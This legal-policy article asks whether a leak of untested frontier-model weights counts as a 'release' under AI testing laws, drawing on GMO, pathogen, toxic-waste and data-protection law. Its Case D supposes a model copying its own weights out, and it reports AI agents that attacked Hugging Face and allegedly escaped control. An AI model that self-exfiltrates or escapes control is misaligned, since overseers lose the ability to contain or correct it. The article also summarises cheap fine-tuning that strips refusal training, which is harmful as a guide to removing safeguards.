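# When untested AI model weights leak: does the developer breach its release obligations?

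## What a weight leak is and what testing mandates require

Some laws and bills require the developer of a powerful AI model to test it, or to publish an assessment of its risks, before releasing it. The European Union's AI Act includes such rules. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Congress is considering stricter bills.

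Under pre-release rules, a developer trains a model, assesses it, and then chooses when to release it. But a model is a set of computer files, which a thief could take or an employee could publish by mistake before the assessment is complete. Outsiders would then have the model even though the developer never decided to give it to them. Whether the developer has broken the rule depends on how the law words its duties and on what counts as a release.

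Weight leaks have few precedents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led in its original version, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and modify the model without its developer.

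That makes the files very valuable for their size. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in data centers, points out that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while a competitor who obtains the weights can run or adapt the model at negligible extra cost. RAND, a research organization, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

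Weights are easy to guard in one respect, because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers until the model has customers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Serving customers means loading copies of the weights onto rented chips and into shared data centers in many places. An untested model probably exists in fewer copies, though the developer's own researchers need access to it, and outside testers may too.

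Once model weights leak, the developer cannot get them back. Sites that host models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not anyone who has already saved the files or found them on another site. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once, but it cannot make people with leaked copies install an update.

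### What a leaked model may lack

Developers protect a released model with several safeguards, most of which are outside the weights. Refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests, changes the weights themselves, so any copy of them includes it. Input and output filters are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. Developers also monitor use of the model through their API, the interface through which customers send requests to the developer's servers, and can intervene if they see signs of danger. Someone who runs a private copy does so without the developer's filters or monitoring. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, and it applies equally to stolen models.

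The refusal training that leaks with the weights is easy to remove by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the evidence: Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues stripped safeguards with roughly one hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken safeguards. These experiments used models far smaller than today's largest, so fine-tuning a current frontier model would presumably cost more, though hardly enough to deter a state. Closed models can have the same weakness. Zhan and colleagues did something similar to one through the fine-tuning service its developer sold, but a developer can shut down such a service, while it can't stop others from fine-tuning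 leaked weights.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data protects better than other measures after a theft, because the thief has to teach the model that material from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says such filtering is ten times as effective as defenses added after training, though it may weaken the model's useful abilities.

An untested model may have weaker safeguards than a released one. Developers usually do refusal training after the main training run and adjust it in light of test results, so weights that leak partway through development may have had little or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes stolen closed weights as "potentially without any of the mitigations" that accompany an open release. Without an assessment, the developer also does not know what the model can do in hostile hands, and so cannot tell a government or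 a hospital network what to prepare for.

### Events that resemble a leak

A weight leak is any transfer of model weights out of the developer's control that the developer did not authorize. It may result from theft, an accident, or the actions of an insider, someone the developer gave the weights to, or the model itself. The press also calls some related events leaks, but they raise different legal questions.

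Unauthorized remote access to a model differs from a weight leak. An intruder who steals a password to a developer's internal tools can use an unreleased model, perhaps for weeks, and may do serious harm with it. But the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the intruder loses access when the developer closes the account.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the three US agencies stated that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes the aim as cheaper and faster alternatives to the originals. Distillation produces a new model with its own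 weights and does not copy the original weights. It also needs many outputs, so its target will nearly always be a model that customers can already use. Any pre-release duty will already have fallen due by then, so distillation matters little to the question of untested models.

Whether a developer releases a model's weights openly or they leak to the public, anyone can download them from then on. A developer that plans to publish weights can first retrain the model for harm and measure how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025, and reported that the maliciously tuned versions stayed below its high-risk thresholds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such worst-case testing before release among its priorities. A developer that intends to keep its weights private has less reason to run that test,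 since its customers will only use the model with filters in place. A model can thus pass every test for release through an API without being tested for what people could do with its weights. The FRONTIER Act addresses this gap when the developer itself releases the weights. It lists such a release as an example of a "substantial modification," a change in how developers deploy a model that calls for a new risk assessment.

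### How a pre-release mandate works

A pre-release mandate has four parts: a covered model, a release trigger, a duty that must be met before the trigger, and a penalty. The release trigger is the event that makes the duty apply, described in terms such as "deploy," "make available" or "place on the market."

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act is a useful example, although it is not law and Rep. Trahan has since revised it. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or when deploying such a model, a developer must publish a transparency report on its capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but it excludes giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per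 day, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026).

California's and New York's laws have largely the same structure, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* shows. The term "testing mandate" slightly overstates what they require. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments before deploying a model, but they still decide whether to deploy it. Other regimes make release conditional. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, developers are supposed to proceed only once every systemic risk is at an acceptable level, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Even without such a statute, the Trump administration already regularly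 prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria," according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to publish its report and launch the model in June. In April, someone copies the weights. The developer owed no report in April because it had not deployed the model, and if it then cancels the launch, it will not owe one in June either. Strangers have an unassessed model, but there is no breach of the testing duty to penalize unless the leak itself counts as a deployment.

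Requiring tests earlier narrows this gap. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. A model stolen after the company's staff had started using it would then already have been tested. A model stolen during training would still be untested. It might even fall outside the law, because a half-trained model may not yet have crossed the 10^26 threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, but the definition of the model itself depends on the computing already used.

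### Three duties that a leak can engage

These laws require more than testing before release, so a developer that has not breached the testing duty may still have breached another. Article 55 of the EU AI Act lists security and incident reporting separately from evaluation. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorized access. The companies' own policies also put information security and deployment safeguards under separate headings, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

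The duty to secure weights applies for as long as a developer holds the weights of a covered model, whether or not it has released the model, so most complaints about a leak belong under this duty. California's definition of catastrophic risk, as CounselStack reproduces it, covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its deployment. But a duty to secure weights seldom requires the developer to succeed in preventing a leak. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, the document in which it explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and the framework must cover how it protects nonpublic weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. A developer has arguably complied if it follows its framework fully and still loses the weights, but it is in breach if it ignores the framework, even if the weights are never stolen.

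The duty to report begins after an incident. The FRONTIER Act defines "critical safety incident" to include unauthorized access to weights and their exfiltration, or removal from the developer's systems. The state definitions are narrower. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, so a theft may go unreported until it causes such harm. Once the duty applies, developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Reporting gives the authorities some warning of what is in circulation, though it cannot bring the weights back.

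### Four test cases

Leaks differ in who causes them and what the developer could have done about them. Four cases, each involving an untested model, cover most of the range.

**Case A: the state thief.** A foreign intelligence service steals the weights from a developer that took every reasonable precaution. This scenario is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and notes that private companies lack governments' classified threat intelligence.

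In **Case B (misconfiguration)**, an employee sets a storage folder to public, and anyone who finds it can download the weights. The developer's own staff, not an attacker, made the model available in the ordinary sense of the phrase, though nobody at the company meant to.

**Case C: the trusted recipient.** The developer gives a copy to a customer or an outside tester, who posts it online. The developer chose to hand over the weights, but only to one party and on conditions. Under a definition like the FRONTIER Act's, giving a customer a copy to use is already a deployment, so the developer had to meet the duty by the handover, before the leak. A copy given to a tester for evaluation, however, is exempt.

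**Case D: self-exfiltration.** The model copies its own weights out of the developer's storage, without any action by a person outside the company. The nearest events so far are escapes from testing. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over allegedly unsafe testing, with claims that its agents escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Hugging Face attack was an intrusion into another company's systems, not a model copying out its own weights, but it makes Case D much less far-fetched.

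## Whether a leak counts as a release

To penalize a developer under the testing duty in any of these four cases, a regulator would have to show that the leak was a release. The argument for treating it as one is short:

1. A pre-release mandate exists to keep untested models away from outsiders.
2. After a leak, outsiders have an untested model.
3. The developer controlled whether that could happen.
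4. So the developer has done what the mandate forbids.

The steps of this argument differ a lot in strength, and the last is the weakest. The argument is still appealing, because an attack with a stolen model harms a hospital just as much as it would if the developer had meant to share the model.

### Testing the argument

The claim about purpose is truer of some mandates than of others. The EU's code of practice makes release conditional on acceptable risk, so part of its purpose is plainly to keep untested models away from outsiders. California's and New York's laws only require disclosure, so a developer may deploy a model even with alarming test results. Such a law could exist mainly to inform customers and the public, not people who steal the model. Still, even a disclosure rule is meant to make the developer examine the model while it can still fix it and to give everyone else some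 warning, and a leak defeats both aims.

A harder objection is that most of these laws already deal with theft under their security and reporting duties. A legislature that wrote those rules probably did not think that "deploy" already covered theft. Defenders of the argument that a leak is a release can answer that duties often overlap. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist has broken two rules. Even if leaks were releases, a security duty would still matter, because it applies to careless developers whose weights nobody has stolen yet. And where the security duty only holds a company to a framework that it wrote itself, the testing duty could add a requirement that the company did not set. These answers show that one leak could breach both duties, but not that the legislature intended this. Where a statute has a provision on theft, a court will probably start with it.

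Few would dispute that outsiders have the model after a leak, but it may matter how many. An intelligence service that steals weights has strong reasons to keep them secret, and it would be odd to call a model "available" when one such agency is hiding it. But the FRONTIER Act's definition covers making a model available to a third party, so a single recipient may be enough. If the developer encrypted the files and the thief lacks the key, no outsider has a usable model.

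Control varies much more. A developer that left a folder open had full control over whether outsiders could get the weights, while one that faced a hostile state may have had very little. Critics will add that a theft is the thief's act, but courts do sometimes hold one person responsible for what another did, typically where the first had a duty to guard against it. The developer, not the thief, decides how many copies exist, who can reach them and how early to test. This answers the critics well if the developer was careless. If it was careful, the only control left to point to is that it could have declined to train the model, and every manufacturer has that kind of control over the theft of its goods.

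Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because failing to prevent something is different from doing it. Release triggers describe things that companies do, and a shop hasn't sold its stock if burglars take it overnight. A US federal appeals court drew a similar line in a dispute over polluted land. It held that contamination which spread passively while a company owned the site was not "disposal," according to ELR's case summary, *United States v. CDMG Realty Co* (1996).

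However, this objection reads words more strictly than ordinary English does. Someone who leaves a box of fireworks on a school wall has made them available to children, whatever he intended. The objection is therefore strong when a rule says "deploy" or "place on the market" and weaker when it says "make available." A legislature can also override the objection with a definition, as Congress did for hazardous substances.

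Any developer facing fines as large as those in the FRONTIER Act would also invoke the American principle of lenity. Under this principle, courts resolve real doubts about a penal statute in the defendant's favor, because people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. Courts apply lenity most firmly to crimes and less predictably to civil penalties, and only after the usual methods of interpretation have failed, so it won't help a developer when the statute's definition is clear. It could help against a regulator who argues that "deploy" includes having the weights stolen, since no clear definition supports that reading.

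### Three readings of a release trigger

The disagreement is about what a release trigger means. On the voluntary-act reading, only a developer's own decision to give others access is a release. On the fault reading, a leak is also a release if the developer could foresee it and failed to take reasonable care. On the outcome reading, a model is released once outsiders have it, whatever the developer did. A statute's wording can favor one of these readings. The phrases "foreseeably public" in California's SB 1047 and "foreseeably available" in New York's RAISE Act seem to leave room for the fault reading, while the word "deploy" alone does not suggest it.

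The table applies the readings to the four cases, with an outside tester as the recipient in Case C.

| Case | Voluntary-act reading | Fault reading | Outcome reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: state thief | No release | No release, since the developer took reasonable care | Release |
| B: misconfiguration | No release | Release, if someone downloads the weights | Release, if someone downloads the weights |
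| C: trusted recipient | No release | Depends on how the developer chose and restricted the tester | Release |
| D: self-exfiltration | No release | Depends on whether the developer could foresee the escape and how it contained the model | Unclear until a person outside has the weights |

In Case A most people would side with the developer, and it is a violator only under the outcome reading. If a developer builds something dangerous before knowing how dangerous it is, that is a reason to fine it for the harm that results, but it has little to do with whether the developer released anything.

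Case B is a problem for the voluntary-act reading because the weights were available in the ordinary sense, although nobody decided to share them. A supporter could reply that the employee changed the setting on purpose, but the employee may only have wanted to let a colleague in. It would be odd if a company's liability depended on whether a court described the act as "changing a setting" or "publishing a model." The other two readings have a smaller problem. If the developer closes the folder before anyone finds it, there is no leak and so no release, even though the developer was just as careless.

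In Case C the readings differ only if the recipient was a tester, since giving a copy to a customer is already a deployment. The tester chose to post the weights, so on the voluntary-act reading there is no release. On the fault reading, no developer can claim after the LLaMA leak that it didn't know this might happen, but whether the leak counts as a release depends on details such as how the developer vetted the tester and whether remote access would have worked as well as a copy.

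Case D fits none of the readings well. The developer didn't decide to release anything, so on the voluntary-act reading there is no release unless a court treats the model's acts as the developer's own. A court might do so, since a company whose automated mailing system sends out confidential files can't easily blame the system. The fault reading requires that the developer could have foreseen the escape. Testing is how a developer finds out what its model might do, so one that tests late could plead ignorance caused by its own delay. A court could rule out that defence by treating early testing as part of reasonable care. Even the outcome reading gives no clear answer, because a model that copies itself to a rented server has left the developer's control, but no outsider knows they have it.

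The fault and outcome readings also make the deadline for assessing a model unpredictable. A developer normally picks its release date, but a theft could happen at any time. If every leak is a release, the only safe course is to finish assessing a model before anyone could steal it, which may mean during training, when there is no finished model to assess. The fault reading reduces this problem because an early theft doesn't put a careful developer in breach, but a careless one still faces a deadline that it learns of only after missing it.

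If a leak counted as a release, the penalty would also not depend on how careless the developer was. Suppose two developers have equally bad security. One finished its tests on Monday, and the other expects to finish on Friday. If thieves copy both models on Wednesday, only the second developer has breached the testing duty. An untested model will often be the more dangerous one to lose, but tests by themselves don't change the weights. If the second developer would have responded to bad results by putting a stricter filter on its API, thieves would have got the same model on Saturday, after the tests were finished.

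### Laws that separate an escape from a release

The European rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) are the closest in structure to a pre-release mandate. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), anyone who wants to release a GMO must first assess its environmental risks, notify the national authority and wait for consent. Part of the preamble's reasoning, that organisms may reproduce and cross frontiers and that the effects of releasing them may be irreversible, would also apply to model weights. But the duty applies to "deliberate release," which the directive defines as an "intentional introduction into the environment" without specific containment measures. A microbe that escapes from a laboratory through a broken filter does not meet that definition.

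The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), a separate law on contained use, covers escapes of modified microbes. It defines an "accident" as a significant and unintended release that could endanger health or the environment. So EU law uses the word "release" for an escape, but limits the testing duty to "deliberate" releases.

This division leaves less of a gap than it might, because the laboratory must assess the risks of its work with the microbe before starting. It must also assign the work to one of four classes, each with its own level of containment, and apply the stricter measures if in doubt about the class. Work in the two riskiest classes needs the authority's consent. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, an emergency plan must exist before the work begins. After an accident, the laboratory must immediately tell the authority what escaped, in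 what quantity, and what it has done about it.

Together the two directives support the voluntary-act reading, since EU lawmakers wrote separate duties for accidents instead of extending the pre-release duty to cover them. But a developer that cited the directives would be relying on only part of the scheme, under which any microbe in a European laboratory should already have been assessed, apart from types that the law treats as safe. By contrast, a developer can lawfully keep an unassessed model on its servers if its only duty to assess the model falls due at release.

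Some details of the rules on deliberate release are less helpful to developers. The preamble to the European Union's 2001 directive calls for penalties for unlawful releases, "particularly as a result of negligence." This is consistent with a duty limited to intentional acts if someone can introduce an organism on purpose while being careless about what it is, like a farmer who sows a contaminated batch of seed without checking. The nearest equivalent for AI is a developer that means to publish one model and uploads the wrong file. The developer intended to publish something, so a court might call that a release even on the voluntary-act reading, which would exclude a theft.

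The directive also treats making GMOs available to third parties as placing them on the market, whether or not anyone pays, but it exempts work under strict containment. The FRONTIER Act's exception for outside testers depends on why the developer hands over the model, not on how well the tester guards the copy.

The comparison between microbes and weights fails because leaked weights do nothing until someone loads them onto hardware, and that person has usually sought them out. An escaped microbe may die out, or it may spread without anyone's help. The EU's definition of an accident fits an equipment failure, such as a broken filter, much better than it fits a theft.

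American rules on dangerous pathogens list theft separately from release. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) applies to a list of germs and poisons, including Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin, that laboratories must generally register to hold. A registered laboratory needs a security plan sufficient to protect these agents against "unauthorized access, theft, loss, or release."

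The reporting rules for laboratories treat theft and loss separately from release. After a theft or loss, a laboratory must immediately notify both the responsible federal agency and law enforcement, even if it has since recovered the material, and report how much went missing and from which room. The rules define a release as an escape of the agent that exposes staff or goes beyond the primary containment barriers. After a release, the laboratory must report what environment the agent reached, how many people it may have exposed and what hazards it poses. The Federal Select Agent Program's instructions for the reporting form, *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)*, have a section for each event, and the sections on theft and loss include a question about possible exposure. A theft can therefore raise concerns about exposure without counting as a release.

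In this vocabulary, Case A is a theft, while Cases B and D look more like releases because the material gets past a barrier before anyone takes it. None of the three readings matches this usage exactly. A pathogen can be released without any decision by the laboratory, contrary to the voluntary-act reading, and a theft is not a release however careless the laboratory was, contrary to the other two. The rule on transfers may be a better comparison for a word like "deploy". Under that rule, a laboratory may hand an agent only to a registered recipient and needs federal authorization first. Because the laboratory chooses to make a transfer, the rules on pathogens support the voluntary-act reading for "deploy".

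The regulators could keep these categories apart because they could punish bad security without calling it a "release". The security rules are detailed, and violating them carries separate civil penalties. For the most dangerous agents, the Code of Federal Regulations requires at least three physical barriers, plus either a security response within 15 minutes or barriers strong enough to delay intruders until help arrives. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox needs a Top Secret clearance. An AI developer's duty to follow its own framework is weak by comparison, and the weaker the security duty, the more tempting it is to use the testing duty to punish bad security.

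An inventory can reveal that a vial of a pathogen has been stolen, but not that model weights have been copied, because copying leaves the original file in place. Pathogens such as Ebola virus are also not ordinarily released to the public, so the drafters of the pathogen rules never had to decide what follows when one gets out before its pre-release tests.

### A law under which leaking is releasing

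The best support for the outcome reading comes from the law on toxic waste. CERCLA, the 1980 statute behind the US Superfund program, makes companies pay for cleaning up hazardous substances. Its definition of "release," in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, includes things people do, such as pumping and dumping, and things that can happen without anyone acting, such as leaking, escaping and leaching. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Definition of "release"* notes that abandoning barrels counts too. The statute has a separate term, "federally permitted release," for discharges that comply with a permit, so "release" on its own covers both authorized and accidental events.

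Being careful does not usually protect a company from liability under CERCLA. Liability is strict, and the government generally need not prove that the defendant caused the release, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York explained in *United States v. Hooker Chemicals & Plastics Corp* (1988). The court described the three available defenses as narrow: an act of God, an act of war, and the act of a third party.

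The third-party defense matters most for theft. A company can rely on it only if it proves by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that it took due care with the substance and took precautions against the third party's foreseeable acts. Employees, agents and nearly everyone the company has a contract with do not count as third parties under this section of the U.S. Code.

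These rules would produce fairly sensible results if applied to weights. In Case A the developer escapes liability if it can prove that it took care. In Case B it is liable because an employee opened the folder. In Case C it is liable if it had a contract with the tester, which seems harsh if it chose the tester well. In Case D it would struggle to describe its own model as a third party, because the statute's definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies and governments but not machines. A model that copies itself out of storage looks more like a drum that corrodes from the inside. CERCLA thus combines an outcome reading of "release" with a fault-based defense for leaks that strangers cause.

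Developers can use the same comparison to argue that a leak is not a release, though. Congress covered leaks by writing "leaking" and "escaping" into the definition, and a court may infer that an AI statute without such words covers less. The ruling on passive contamination in the ELR summary supports this argument, because the court declined to extend "disposal," another word in the environmental statute, to pollution that had moved by itself.

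CERCLA also serves a different purpose from a testing mandate. Courts use it to decide who pays to clean up contaminated soil, and a broad definition of "release" suits that purpose because somebody has to pay even if nobody was at fault. A testing mandate requires developers to test a model by a certain time, and they can't reliably comply if a thief determines that time. A weight leak also leaves no site to clean up, since people keep copying the weights, whereas contaminated soil mostly stays in place.

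### Who must prove that the security was good enough

Of the three readings, the fault reading best matches intuition across the four cases, but it is hard to enforce because someone has to show that the developer's precautions fell short, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. European data-protection law offers a solution to this problem.

In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and that personal data held there had appeared online. The attack affected more than 6 million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that criminals would misuse her data and might even blackmail or kidnap her. The agency replied that it had taken all necessary measures and could not be liable for an attack by people who did not work for it. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the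 European Union how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the court answered in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Case C-340/21, 2023).

The Court held that a breach by outsiders does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. It reasoned that the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, not security that prevents every breach. The regulation also requires an organization to be able to show that its measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every breach proved that they were not.

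But the Court put the burden of proof on the organization that held the data. If victims had to prove that the measures were inappropriate, it said, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect. Judges must look at the measures the organization actually took, how it applied them and what difference they made, taking into account the risks, the state of the art and the cost. They can't consider only what the organization intended to do, and an expert's report doesn't automatically settle whether the measures were appropriate.

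The Court's treatment of the hackers also bears on the objection that a theft is the thief's act. A court can attribute the hackers' breach to the organization only if the organization made it possible by failing in its own duties. Even then, the organization avoids liability if it proves that its failure did not cause the damage.

A few months later, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a company's responsibility for its employees in *GP v juris GmbH* (2024). A lawyer kept receiving advertising from a legal database company after objecting to it, and the company blamed a member of staff who had ignored instructions. The Court held that this was no excuse, because an organization must make sure its employees follow its instructions. A developer in Case B therefore could not simply blame the person who opened the folder. A developer in Case A would have a good defense, but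 it would need records to prove its care. Saying that professionals had robbed it would not be enough.

For weights, the two rulings suggest a version of the fault reading in which the developer has to prove that it took care, but they do not show that a leak is a release. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, for example, unauthorized disclosure. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated the Bulgarian case as a possible failure of security, not as a decision by the tax agency to publish the data. The rulings are therefore more relevant to a developer's duty to secure its model than to its duty to test it.

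The reversed burden of proof is also hard to apply to weight leaks. It comes from the GDPR's explicit principle of accountability. Under a statute without that principle, a regulator seeking a penalty would normally have to prove the violation. The Bulgarian plaintiffs also knew that the breach had exposed their data, and the Court accepted that fear of misuse can itself count as damage (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release *Cybercrime*, 2023). After a weight leak, nobody knows who the victims will be until someone does harm with the model.

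## California's SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, so no developer had to comply with it. The bill is still relevant because it set its own security standard instead of holding companies to their promises, and because its release trigger included the word "foreseeably". Both houses passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in late August after amending it ten times. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them.

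Newsom's concerns were about which models the bill covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), so the veto had little to do with leaks. He then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Exactly a year after the veto, he approved a successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

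### Security before training began

Section 22603(a)(1) required developers, before they started training a covered model, to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can attack by several routes, including hacking, physical intrusion and deception. In practice, such adversaries are mostly intelligence services and groups that work for them.

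SB 1047 would have required developers to have adequate protections in place before training began. Weights can be stolen before a pre-release test, but they could not have been stolen before this duty fell due, because none existed yet. A developer that began training without those protections would have been in breach from the first day, even if nothing was ever stolen. If someone stole a half-trained copy, the state could have pointed to that earlier breach, even if the copy was not yet a "covered model".

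The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol before training, and then follow it. The protocol resembles the frontier AI framework in the FRONTIER Act, but SB 1047 required it in addition to the statutory security standard. A company could therefore fully follow a weak protocol and still violate (a)(1).

Earlier drafts dealt with leaks more directly. The California Legislature's draft of April 16, 2024 called for protections against theft and against "inadvertent release or escape of the model weights from the developer's custody", and the June 5 draft kept that wording. Amendments proposed later that month in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) removed it. The committee's analysis explains most of its changes at length but gives no reason for this one. It says the amendments overall clarify and strengthen the bill, so the committee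 probably did not mean to excuse leaks.

The deletion matters more for some leaks than for others. "Unauthorized access" clearly covers theft. It fits less well when an employee sets a folder to public, because the system then lets strangers download the weights, even though nobody in charge approved it. It hardly fits a model that copies itself out of storage, since that can happen without an outsider accessing anything. A developer could argue that the drafters had included words for accidents and escapes and then removed them. But Section 7 of the final bill, which appears in the California Legislature's comparison of versions, would have required courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. That would probably be enough to cover the open folder, though it might not be enough to cover the escape.

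### When the assessment fell due

The testing duty in section 22603(b) required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", and to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to it. Unlike a disclosure law, section 22603(c) prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

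Critical harms under the bill included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime.

Either of two events triggered both the assessment and the prohibition. One was using the model for any purpose not exclusively related to training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. A company whose engineers used a new model to write ordinary product code would have had to assess it by then, months before any launch. If thieves later took the still unassessed model, the company would already have broken the rule, whether or not theft counts as a release.

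The other event was making the model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". This is the relevant trigger for a model that leaks during training or evaluation.

### Whether "foreseeably public" includes a leak

On the fault reading, a developer with poor security makes its model available for foreseeably public use, because anyone could predict that weights in an open folder will end up on a download site. Foreseeability is also a standard term in negligence law, which holds people responsible for harm they could have anticipated and failed to prevent. A regulator might argue that the word "foreseeably" would be unnecessary if only deliberate public launches counted.

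On the voluntary-act reading, the developer must still *make* the model available to someone, and "foreseeably" concerns what happens next. Suppose a company sends its weights to several hundred approved researchers and says the release is not public. It can foresee that the files will spread, as LLaMA's did. "Foreseeably" prevents the company from avoiding the assessment by calling a wide distribution private, so the word has a use even if it never applies to theft.

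Other provisions also favor the voluntary-act reading:

- The developer had to keep its test records for as long as the model was "made available" for such use, plus five years. Nobody can recall leaked weights, so if a leak counted, the period might never end.
- It owed the attorney general a compliance statement within 30 days of first making the model available. A company that didn't know about a theft would miss that deadline without any way of meeting it.
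- The definition of a reportable incident lists theft, inadvertent release and escape by name. The drafters had the vocabulary for leaks and did not use it in the trigger.

The first two points suggest that the drafters pictured a launch on a date the developer knew. But a court could still decide that a leak triggers the assessment and then read the paperwork rules more flexibly.

The bill's drafting history helps only a little in deciding whether a leak triggers the duties. In the April draft, the duties applied before "initiating the commercial, public, or widespread use" of a model, which sounds like something only the developer can do. The committee's June text instead referred to making the model "available for commercial or public use", and "foreseeably public" had been added by August 22. The change from "initiating" to "making available" loosens the link to a decision by the developer.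 But the committee presented its change as a way to fix the old instruction to "refrain from" initiating a dangerous release, which it feared only required developers to try to avoid one.

Even on the fault reading, a secret theft would not have been a release under SB 1047 unless public use was also foreseeable, perhaps because the thieves were likely to post the files or sell them widely. "Foreseeably" modifies "public", not "commercial", and a foreign intelligence service that hides stolen weights on its own servers is not making public use of them. The FRONTIER Act's trigger, by contrast, requires only a third party.

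The voluntary-act reading seems better for theft. The arguments are much closer for the open folder, because an employee of the developer has put the weights where the public can get them.

### What the bill required for a stolen copy

The bill applied to copies of a model as well as the original. An unmodified copy of a covered model was a "covered model derivative", even if it was stolen. The committee adopted this wording to close a loophole, not to address theft. Earlier drafts exempted derivative models from most duties and counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other hardware and claimed the exemption. Under the new wording, however, several duties applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer", which excludes a stolen copy.

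| Provision | Application to a stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity protections | None after the theft, since the developer no longer controls the copy |
| Full shutdown | None, for the same reason |
| Incident reports | The theft itself, but probably not later events involving the copy |
| Other measures to prevent unreasonable risks | Yes, though the measures were due before training |
| Safeguards and traceability | Yes, but only once one of the assessment triggers had occurred |

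The shutdown duty shows why the limit was needed. The April draft defined a full shutdown as stopping the model on every device in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Read literally, that included the thief's devices, where no developer could stop the model. Open-source developers had a similar worry about lawfully downloaded copies, and the committee narrowed the definition largely to reassure them.

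The provisions without the "controlled" limit could still have mattered. Section 22603(a)(8) required reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to keep covered models and their derivatives from posing unreasonable risks. For a model that a state might well steal, those measures could have included filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The bill doesn't mention such filtering, and a court might have read the clause more narrowly.

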